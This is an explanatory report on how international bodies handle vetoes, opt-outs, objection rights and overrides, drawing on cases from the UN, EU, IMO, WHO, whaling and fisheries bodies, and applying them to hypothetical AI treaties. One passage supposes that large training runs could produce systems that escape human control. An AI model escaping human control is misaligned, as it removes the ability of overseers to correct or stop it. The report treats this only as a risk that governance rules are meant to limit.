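| One vote each, simple majority | 3 of 5 | Any three members |
| One vote each, two-thirds | 4 of 5 | Any two members |
| Weighted, 60 per cent | 60 of 100 | A with any partner; B with any two of C, D and E |
| Weighted, two-thirds | 67 of 100 | A alone; B with C or D; C, D and E together |
| Weighted, 85 per cent | 85 of 100 | A alone; B alone; any two of C, D and E |

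With equal votes and a two-thirds rule, E can block a proposal with any one of the other four. With weighted votes and the same threshold, A can block a proposal alone. B and E together fall one vote short of blocking, and without A or B, E needs both C and D. The weighting therefore gives A a veto that the agreement does not mention, and A would lose it if the threshold fell to 60 per cent.

The United States has this kind of veto in the International Monetary Fund, where amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85 per cent of the votes. It holds a little over 16 per cent and is the only member that can block them alone.

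Some bodies limit the power of a few members to block decisions. Most decisions in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot block a law alone, although they have well over 35 per cent of the population. An early rule at Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite network, put a time limit on blocking. According to Forethought, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could find elsewhere, so European members could only delay a decision.

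### The veto in the Security Council

Under the UN Charter, a substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members vetoes it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can signal dislike of a resolution but still let it pass. The ten elected members have no individual veto, but any seven of them can block a decision by not voting for it.

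A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to protect itself. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution, supported by 11 members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Days later the General Assembly voted 141 to five for a non-binding resolution condemning the invasion. The veto blocked Council action but not criticism, which suits a government that cares more about enforcement than reputation.

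### The Luxembourg compromise and the emergency brake

European governments have tried weaker forms of veto. In the summer of 1965 France stopped attending meetings of the Council of the European Economic Community. It was in dispute with its five partners over farm spending and disliked the majority voting that the treaty would extend in January 1966. The boycott ended that month with an agreement in Luxembourg that, when a majority decision touched a member's "very important interests", ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that in such cases the discussion must continue until they were unanimous. Its partners did not agree, and the six governments recorded their disagreement.

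For many years after the Luxembourg compromise, ministers avoided outvoting a colleague who claimed that a vital interest was at stake, because each could expect to need the same courtesy some day. The compromise did not amend the treaty or give anyone a legal veto. In 1982 the United Kingdom invoked it against a rise in farm prices, but the other governments called a vote and passed the increase. They believed that Britain cared less about the prices than about its budget contribution, which was then under negotiation. In 1985 West Germany used it to block a cut in cereal prices. The compromise worked as long as enough governments were willing to refuse a vote, and they judged for themselves whether the claimed interest was real.

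The EU later wrote a narrower device into its treaties, the emergency brake, which covers a few sensitive subjects. For example, if a government believes that a draft directive on criminal law would affect fundamental aspects of its justice system, it can refer the draft to the European Council, where heads of state and government meet. The legislative process then stops for up to four months. If the leaders reach consensus, the draft goes back to the ministers. If they don't, any nine or more states can adopt the draft among themselves.

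A single government can therefore keep the directive out of its own law but cannot stop nine others from going ahead with it. The brake for social security is stronger, because the leaders can block a draft by taking no action. Governments seem hardly ever to have used either brake formally, though the threat may influence how the Commission drafts EU laws.

### National parliaments and the yellow card

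National parliaments in the EU, which do not sit in the Council, can also object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes, split equally if it has two chambers, making 54 votes across the 27 member states. If objections worth a third of the votes (18) reach the Commission within eight weeks, it must review the proposal, a procedure known as the yellow card. For proposals on police and criminal justice, a quarter (14 votes) is enough. The Commission can then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons.

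The parliaments had reached the threshold three times by November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). The first yellow card, in 2012, was against a proposed regulation on the right to strike, which the Commission withdrew. The second, in 2013, was against a proposal for a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 20 states set up the office without the others. The third, in 2016, came from parliaments in 11 states and was against a revision of the rules on workers sent abroad by their employers. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

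The yellow card's record looks even weaker given the Council's voting rules. The strike regulation and the prosecutor's office both needed unanimity among governments, so a parliament that controlled its own government could already have blocked them. When the Commission withdrew the strike regulation, it denied any breach of subsidiarity and said that the proposal lacked political support. The rules on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, and the yellow card had no effect on them. These are only three cases, but they suggest that the card works mainly when a single government can veto the proposal.

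A stronger version, the orange card, requires a majority of the parliaments' votes and makes it easier for ministers or the European Parliament to reject the draft. No proposal had triggered it by November 2025. National parliaments sent only 14 formal subsidiarity objections in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). A conference of their European affairs committees has asked for ten weeks to object instead of eight, and for a yellow card threshold of a quarter of the votes. The Commission opposes the lower threshold and says it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

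### Does a state need a veto?

The usual argument for giving a state a veto is that it should not be bound on vital matters without its consent, and a majority vote can bind it without that consent.

The first premise depends on when consent has to be given. A state that ratifies a treaty with majority voting has agreed that it may be outvoted. Defenders of the veto reply that such consent is too general to mean much, since a government joining an AI body today cannot foresee what the body will decide in ten years. This reply is good when the mandate is vague, but much weaker when the treaty names the forbidden act, because the state then knew what it was agreeing to.

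A veto limited to vital matters also depends on who decides what is vital. If each state decides for itself, it can claim a veto over anything, as Britain's partners thought Britain had done in 1982. If the other members decide, they can outvote the objecting state on that question too.

The second premise is true only where a majority can make binding decisions, and today's AI bodies can make almost none outside their own internal affairs.

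Even if both premises hold, they do not justify a veto, because a right to exempt itself would keep a state from being bound without stopping everyone else. The argument for a veto therefore needs a third premise, that the decision would harm the state even if it were exempt. This could happen if members voted to relax a limit on dangerous AI training, since a country that kept the old limit at home would face the same risk from its neighbours' systems.

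But this premise also counts against the veto. A state that blocks a new limit exposes other countries to the systems it goes on building, and they have not consented to that either. A veto keeps the existing rule in place, and if there is no rule, the state that wants to build can go ahead.

Forethought takes a more practical argument for unanimity from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. If every state must agree, no decision should leave any of them worse off, and states will join more readily. But a member can hold up even a decision it likes until the others offer it something in return for its vote. In a survey of about a thousand delegates to some 50 international organisations, those working under consensus rules thought their organisations were worse at solving problems. The survey measured opinions, and organisations that need consensus may also have the hardest problems.

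### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The argument over vetoes and dangerous technology goes back to 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that year, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked that punishment, and Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

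Baruch's main reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could, he estimated, have a bomb within 12 months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also thought that no country would give up its strongest weapons without a guarantee that others would keep their word. He deliberately limited the demand to atomic energy and left the rest of the Charter alone.

His proposal is compatible with the principle that states should be bound only by consent, because each state would have agreed to the prohibition and the penalties when it joined. A veto would let a state withdraw that consent after being caught violating the prohibition.

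The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within a week by proposing to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first, while Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed UN meeting. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. For Moscow, giving up the veto meant letting American allies decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the rules and how to respond.

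Other governments had doubts too. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report from that summer, describes delegates who applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. The Soviet Union did not need its veto to block the plan, because the plan required a treaty and a majority vote cannot force a state to sign one.

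The veto clause may not be why the Baruch Plan failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb and might have refused even a plan that left its veto intact.

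Baruch spoke of "those who violate" as if everyone would know who they were, so the Soviet objection to majorities still needs an answer. Someone has to decide whether a violation has occurred, and an accused state may honestly dispute the evidence, as the host state did in the data-centre example. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with part of this problem by requiring a vote to stop an inspection, not to start one. If one party requests a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours, with neither the accuser nor the accused taking part in the vote. The accused cannot veto the inspection, but a hostile majority cannot use this vote to penalise it, because the vote decides only whether the inspection takes place. No party has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work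 against a powerful state.

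## Opting out of a single rule

A government that only wants to exempt itself from a rule does not need a veto if it can opt out. States can opt out by making a reservation when they join a treaty, negotiating a lasting exemption from a policy area, or objecting to a single new rule after a body has adopted it.

### Reservations made on joining

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets a state make a reservation to a treaty unless that treaty forbids it. Some treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, allow only the reservations they name. If a treaty has no rule on reservations, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. This test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention. The judges wanted as many states as possible to join, but not on terms that defeated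 the convention's purpose.

Usually each party, rather than a court, judges whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A party that stays silent for twelve months has accepted the reservation. Suppose a state joins an AI treaty with a reservation excluding the duty to report dangerous incidents. If a second party accepts the reservation, neither owes the other any reports, because a reservation works in both directions. If a third party objects, the reporting duty still doesn't apply between it and the reserving state, so the objection does little more than record a protest. The objector can go further and refuse to have the treaty in force between the two of them, but then the reserving state owes it nothing under the treaty.

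In 2011 the International Law Commission tried to give the test more force. Under its guidelines, an incompatible reservation is void, and the state is presumed to be bound by the whole treaty unless it makes clear that it would rather not be a party at all. However, the guidelines are not legally binding.

States have more control over reservations to a treaty that creates an organisation, because the organisation's competent organ must accept them unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under this default rule, a state that wanted to join WAICO without paying contributions would need the WAICO Council's agreement.

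### Denmark and Ireland in the European Union

Lasting exemptions from a field of policy are harder to get, since the other members have to agree to them. Denmark got its exemptions because the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, could take effect only if all twelve members ratified it. In June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the treaty. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, the other governments agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence and EU-level justice policy. They also confirmed that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. In May 1993, 56.7 per cent of Danish voters approved the treaty.

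The main drawback of these exemptions for Denmark has been lost influence. Its central bank keeps the krone close to the euro but has no seat on the council that sets euro interest rates. In 2015, voters refused to replace the justice opt-out with a right to choose case by case. Denmark then had to give up full membership of Europol, the EU's police agency, and negotiate a more limited arrangement.

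Danish governments can end an opt-out by notifying the other members, but they have promised to hold a referendum first. Voters rejected the euro in 2000. On 1 June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about two thirds voted to end the defence opt-out, and Denmark joined the EU's defence policy a month later. Because Denmark had stayed in the EU, it could join without renegotiating its membership.

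Ireland received guarantees instead of an opt-out after 53.4 per cent of its voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU's institutions, in June 2008. The other governments guaranteed that the treaty would not affect Irish law on abortion, Irish control of taxation or Irish military neutrality, which mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant. The governments also agreed to keep one European commissioner from each country, which changed the plan for every member. In a second referendum in October 2009, 67.1 per cent voted yes. Ireland does have opt-outs from the EU's border-free travel area and from justice policy, but they came from its open border with the United Kingdom.

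### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Edinburgh-style bargaining is too slow for technical rules that change every few years. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, found that even ordinary ratification was too slow. Amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to enter into force. Many of the governments were probably slow to act rather than opposed.

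IMO's solution was tacit acceptance, under which a government's silence counts as consent. The *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, a South African law, reprints the procedure in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The parties adopt it by two thirds of those present and voting.
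3. The committee sets a date at least ten months ahead. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, have objected.
4. Six months later it enters into force for every party except those that have declined it. Until then, a party can also declare that the amendment will bind it only if it gives its express approval.

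The procedure therefore lets dissenting states block an amendment together or opt out of it individually. According to IMO, 108 states are parties to Annex VI, the part of MARPOL on air pollution. If all of them voted and an amendment passed by 72 to 36, the 36 states that voted against it could still block it by objecting in time. The tonnage rule gives particular weight to countries that register foreign-owned ships, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together register more than 40 per cent of the world's fleet.

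Usually no state objects to an amendment. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records that changes to the rules on ships' rubbish entered into force in August 2005 without any objections. IMO amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

### The dispute over the net-zero framework

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a net-zero framework, amendments to Annex VI that would limit greenhouse gas emissions from marine fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. The vote was 63 to 16, according to S&P Global. The shipowners' association BIMCO wrote in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states abstained and the United States was absent.

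When the committee met in October to adopt the framework, the United States asked it to use explicit instead of tacit acceptance. MARPOL permits this. The framework would then have entered into force only after two thirds of the parties (72 governments), with at least half the world's shipping tonnage, had accepted it in writing. It would have bound only the parties that accepted it, and 37 governments could have blocked it by doing nothing.

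The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower process suited such a divided membership. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil warned that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China, which had supported the framework the day before, seemed to favour the American request. The fixed dates in the text also assumed entry into force after 16 months, and BIMCO thought some requirements might become retroactive if ratification took longer.

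The committee never voted on the request. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and won by 57 votes to 49. Opponents could have defeated the framework itself with little more than a third of the votes, but an adjournment probably attracted governments that did not want to be seen voting against a climate measure. ENGINE, a marine fuel news service, reported that the United States repeated its call for explicit acceptance at the committee's spring 2026 meeting, with Russia's support.

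The framework did not come to a vote in December 2026 either. IMO used the day reserved for the adjourned meeting to extend its regular session, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. By then several delegations were arguing that Annex VI could not require ships to make payments. The session ended on 4 December with a three-page outline for a new legal text. Discussions are due to continue on 8 April and 11–14 October 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the new rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting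 the rules into practice later.

The opponents have already won concessions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline drops the framework's two tiers of emission targets, at least at first, and lets companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund meant to help developing countries. Tonga expressed "fundamental concern" about parts of the new text, and Tuvalu's foreign minister talked of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

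The United States is a party to Annex VI and could have declined the amendment for itself, but it worked hard to stop it for everyone, probably because opting out would have achieved little. A party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and MARPOL requires the other parties to treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than their own. American ships would therefore have had to meet the rules in ports such as Rotterdam or Santos. Most American trade also travels on foreign ships, which the opt-out would not have covered. A state that cannot escape a rule by opting out has the same reason to oppose its adoption as a state with no right to opt out.

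### Notified differences in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets a member opt out of a standard if it discloses how its own rule differs. The ICAO Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the members. The standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of members disapprove. A state that finds it impracticable to comply, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members.

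A state that departs from an ICAO standard need not justify the difference, and nobody can refuse it. But other states can refuse to recognise its aircraft's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them are less strict than ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft falls short of an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must record the shortfall, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters. ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions over the high seas, where no state could refuse entry.

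Notified differences work only if states report them, and many report late or not at all. A pilot or regulator abroad may then assume that a country follows a standard when it does not. Openly opting out of a standard is safer than accepting it on paper and ignoring it.

### Rejecting changes to the health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out how states report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. The World Health Assembly, which includes all members of the World Health Organization (WHO), can amend the regulations by majority vote. The amendments then bind every party that does not reject them in time.

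The Assembly adopted its latest large set of amendments on 1 June 2024. They created a new level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and added commitments on access to medicines and finance. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament, governments had ten months from WHO's notification on 19 September to reject the amendments or make reservations. The United Kingdom accepted all of them. Four states had more time because they had rejected an earlier amendment that cut the period from 18 months to ten.

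The United States sent its rejection of the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025, *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*). It had already given notice that it was leaving WHO, but states outside WHO can be parties to the regulations. The US health department warned in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025) that the changes would otherwise bind the country "regardless of the United States' withdrawal". Under tacit acceptance, a government that is leaving an organisation may still be bound by a new rule unless it rejects the rule by the deadline.

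The department also claimed that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts called this "entirely untrue" in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), a fact-checking article from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The mistake did not affect the rejection, because a state does not have to give a reason. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. Earlier versions of the regulations still apply to them, and they can withdraw their rejections at any time.

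Reservations to the regulations face more scrutiny than outright rejections. If a third of the other parties object to a reservation and the state refuses to withdraw it, the Assembly can vote it down as incompatible with the regulations' object and purpose. A state that expects objections to a reservation therefore has a reason to reject the whole set of amendments, including parts it could have accepted.

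### Whaling and the free right to object

A right to object is unconditional when a state can opt out of a rule without giving reasons or accepting another obligation in its place. Members of the International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 convention, have this right. The Commission changes its catch rules by a three-quarters majority, and each government then has 90 days to object. If one does, the others get extra time to object too, so that no government has to accept a limit before learning which competitors will be exempt from it.

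In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected and has never withdrawn its objection. It paused commercial hunting in the late 1980s, resumed in 1993, and now kills several hundred minke whales in a typical year. This is lawful because of the objection, and Norway remains a member in good standing.

Japan objected too, and might never have needed to leave the Commission if it had kept its objection. It withdrew the objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and could not object again because the period for objecting had closed. It went on hunting under permits for scientific research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2018 the Commission refused to let commercial whaling resume, and Japan left in June 2019. It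 now hunts commercially in its own waters and has stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

Iceland did not object to the International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, but it left the Commission in 1992. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation excluding the moratorium. The Commission at first rejected the reservation and treated Iceland as an observer, but in October 2002 it admitted Iceland by a single vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, it had obtained the exemption it had failed to claim twenty years earlier. If every member can do this, a deadline for objections has little effect, so the vote on readmission matters. An AI body could prevent this by requiring returning members to accept all the rules in force.

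Free objection can do more damage when members share a fixed quantity. In 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a total catch of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the European Union 3,400 tonnes. The EU objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. If every member had caught its full quota, the catch would have exceeded the 27,000-tonne total by more than half. That March, Canadian officers fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler on the high seas and seized it. Canada and the EU settled the dispute the next month by agreeing to divide the catch differently.

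### Disciplined objection in the South Pacific

A later convention on high-seas fishing in the South Pacific set a much stricter procedure. A member of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation has 60 days to object to a decision, and can do so only if the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the wider law of the sea. The member must explain its objection in detail and adopt an alternative measure that has an equivalent effect and starts on the same date. A three-person review panel then has 45 days to report on both the grounds for the objection and the alternative measure.

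Russia brought the first case in 2013. The organisation had limited the jack mackerel catch to 360,000 tonnes and divided most of it according to what each member had caught in 2010. Other members disputed Russia's catch figures for that year, and Russia received no share. It objected and set its own quota. The panel agreed that the decision unjustifiably discriminated against Russia, but found that Russia's quota was not equivalent to the decision because it would have come on top of the total limit. It recommended instead that Russia fish only if it became clear that the others would leave part of the 360,000 tonnes uncaught.

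The panel agreed that Russia had been discriminated against, but the limit on the total catch stayed in place. Under the Northwest Atlantic rules of 1995, Russia could have set its own quota and started fishing. Objections do not always succeed under the newer procedure. In 2018 another panel rejected one from Ecuador, which wanted a larger quota.

The procedure suits fisheries particularly well because a panel can compare two catch limits in tonnes, and both sides want fish to remain in the sea. It doesn't help a state that rejects the purpose of a rule, as Norway does with the moratorium on commercial whaling, because a measure that allows any commercial whaling can't be equivalent to a ban.

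### Montreal Protocol adjustments, which bind dissenters

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives parties no right to object to a tighter limit on a chemical it already controls. The parties can change the timetable or permitted quantity for such a chemical through an adjustment. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

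The protocol also forbids reservations. A party that cannot manage without a chemical can ask the others for an exemption. The United States did this for years with methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. The parties, not the exempt state, decide how much to allow.

The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so no party has ever been outvoted on one. They may all have agreed, or some may have given in because they expected to lose a vote. States accepted the majority's power to make adjustments for a named list of substances, and each knew when it joined which of its industries the majority could restrict.

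| Procedure | Time to object | Grounds needed | What the objector must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, MARPOL annexes | At least ten months | None | Nothing at home, but its ships must comply in other parties' ports |
| ICAO standards | 60 days for an amended standard | None | Report the difference |
| Health regulations, rejection of an amendment | Ten months for most parties | None | Follow the earlier version |
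| Whaling Commission | 90 days, longer if another member objects | None | Nothing |
| South Pacific fisheries | 60 days | Discrimination or conflict with the law | Adopt an equivalent measure and face a review panel |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | No right to object | Not applicable | Comply |

### Do opt-outs widen participation at little cost?

Supporters of opt-outs usually argue that they bring in states that would otherwise stay out, and that a few exemptions do little harm to the other members. The evidence for the first claim is hard to interpret, because nobody can know how many of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations would have stayed without a right to reject amendments.

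Denmark offers the closest thing to an experiment on whether opt-outs make a treaty more acceptable. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty without opt-outs in 1992 and accepted it with them eleven months later. The government had changed in between, and voters had seen what might follow from a no vote, but the opt-outs very probably mattered. The International Whaling Commission also suggests that opt-outs help keep states in, since Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium and remains a member, while Japan withdrew its objection and later left.

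The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can attract members without opt-outs. Every UN member has joined it, although it forbids reservations and can bind parties that disagree. It encouraged countries to join by requiring parties to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and by giving developing countries extra time and a fund to pay for the change. Opt-outs are a cheap way to attract members, but existing members with enough money and market power can use measures like these instead.

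How much harm an exemption does depends on the purpose of the rule. Norway's catch is small compared with a minke population of around a hundred thousand in the northeast Atlantic, so its exemption does little harm to a rule meant to conserve the species. But for a government that thinks killing whales is wrong, every whale killed is a harm. In the halibut dispute, one large exemption was enough to make the catch limit ineffective for everyone. One exemption can also lead to others, and the whaling convention allows for this by giving governments extra time to object after the first objection. An opt-out can even benefit the other members if it lets them adopt a stricter rule than the dissenter would have accepted.

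### A labelling standard and a limit on training

Suppose that sixty states agree that images and videos made with AI must carry a machine-readable label, and one of them opts out. The other 59 can still require labels on any system sold in their markets, much as port states apply MARPOL to foreign ships, so companies in the exempt state must comply if they want to export there. The exemption still removes some of the benefit, because forgers will use the unlabelled tools and viewers cannot treat a missing label as proof that a picture is real. But forgers could already strip labels or run modified software, so one more source of unlabelled images makes only a modest difference. An unrestricted right to object, combined with an ICAO-style duty to report differences, would probably be enough for such a standard.

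Opting out has a different effect when the rule limits dangerous training. Suppose the same states forbid training runs above a certain size because the resulting systems might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Five of the sixty have the data centres to exceed the limit. Assume for illustration that each of the five, if exempt, has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster over ten years. With no limit anywhere, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If four comply and one opts out, it is 10 per cent.

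On these numbers, one opt-out still leaves the world much safer than no treaty. But the calculation assumes that the other four states keep complying and that no staff or chips move between countries. Developers barred from large training runs at home would have a strong reason to move both to the exempt state. That could be any of the sixty, if it had enough electricity and let them build. Governments that feared falling behind a rival might then claim exemptions too. If all five trained above the limit, the risk would return to 41 per cent.

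If one state opted out of a rule, the other members could not protect themselves with border controls. Port authorities can turn away a ship, and regulators can keep an unlabelled product off the market, but an AI model trained abroad can cause harm in a country that has banned it. Someone may steal the model and run it elsewhere, or use it to design a virus that spreads across borders.

The South Pacific procedure is a possible middle course, but it would be harder to apply to AI than to fishing. A state could object to a limit on computing power if it adopted an equally effective safeguard, such as tighter control over what its developers train and how they test it. A panel would then have to decide whether the two were equivalent, with no measure as simple as tonnes of mackerel. It would also have to rule quickly, or the objector would have to keep to the limit until it did. The Russian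 case took about two and a half months from objection to finding, and a developer could complete a large training run in that time.

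## Overriding a body and taking back its powers

A state that missed the deadline for opting out of a decision, or wants to get rid of it entirely, needs an override. How much an override helps depends on who can set the decision aside, what majority they need, and who is no longer bound by it afterward.

A collective override cancels a decision for every member, while a national override cancels it only in the country whose parliament, government or court refuses to apply it. If the assembly of the sixty-state computing treaty annulled the order to shut the data centre, nobody could enforce the order any longer. If the host state's supreme court annulled it instead, the machines could restart, but the other fifty-nine states would still regard the order as valid and could treat the host state as in breach.

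### Uniting for Peace

The UN General Assembly cannot cancel a Security Council veto, but it can take up the matter that the veto blocked. It adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950, after the permanent members had split over the Korean War. Under the resolution, the Assembly can recommend collective measures if a veto (or, on most readings, the threat of one) keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. These measures can include armed force if a state has already broken the peace.

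Nine of the Security Council's 15 members can call an emergency session of the General Assembly, and the permanent members cannot veto the request because it counts as procedural. A majority of all UN members can also call one. Resolutions at these sessions need a two-thirds majority, according to Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023). United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) counts 12 uses of the procedure by August 2024. The Council made eight of the requests and the wider membership made four.

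In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action on the attack on Egypt, the Assembly called for foreign forces to withdraw and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. British and French troops had left by the end of the year. In another session that year, the Assembly called on Soviet troops to leave Hungary, but they stayed. American financial pressure on Britain probably explains more of this difference than anything in the resolutions. In December 2017, the United States vetoed a Council draft on the status of Jerusalem. The Assembly passed a similar text three days later by 128 votes to nine, with 35 abstentions, according to United Nations voting records, but the United States still opened its embassy in Jerusalem the following May.

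The procedure gives the Assembly no new powers, so it can only make a recommendation, and the vetoed draft still fails. It also helps only when the Security Council fails to act. If the Council has imposed sanctions with no end date, the Assembly cannot lift them, and any permanent member can veto a Council resolution to do so. A state joining an AI body should check whether repealing a decision takes the same large majority as adopting it, because the decision could then stay in force long after most members have stopped supporting it.

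### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can collectively override a panel's ruling in a trade dispute, but they have never done so. A ruling takes effect once the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts it. The body must adopt the ruling unless one of the parties appeals or every member present agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. The winner is also a member, so the others could reject the ruling only if the winner agreed. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so the loser could block it.

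The same rule applies to setting up a panel. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November 2026 to examine extra American duties on its goods, and that the United States objected. Such an objection can block a request only once. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless Brazil joins a consensus against it.

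If an AI treaty protected its inspectors' findings in this way, the host state could overturn the finding about its data centre only with the agreement of all sixty members, including any that had reported it. This override would correct a finding so bad that even the winning side regretted it, but it would not help a state that had lost and merely disliked the result.

### ICANN's Empowered Community

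The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses. Until 2016 it did part of this work under a contract with the United States government, which could decline to renew it. When that contract ended, ICANN's bylaws gave powers over its board to an Empowered Community of five groups. They represent regional address registries, managers of country domains, organisations with an interest in generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments.

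ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set a different threshold for each power.

| Power | Groups needed to reach a public forum | Groups needed to decide | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 2 | 3 | 1 |
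| Remove the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A budget challenge can take up to 70 days. One group has 21 days to accept an individual's petition, then seven more days to find a second group that supports it. A public forum must take place within the next 21 days, and the groups then have 21 more to decide. Rejecting the budget requires the support of four of the five groups, and a group that doesn't answer counts as abstaining, so the budget stands if any two don't respond. Governments cannot vote on a challenge to a board decision that rests on their own formal advice, and such a challenge needs the support of only three groups.

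The community seems never to have rejected a budget or removed a director. In June 2025, according to Domain Incite, the users' committee became the first group to seek a community request for reconsideration, because ICANN's board had postponed an accountability review. No other group supported it. According to BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member*, the managers of country domains shared the concern about delays but thought the review system needed a pause.

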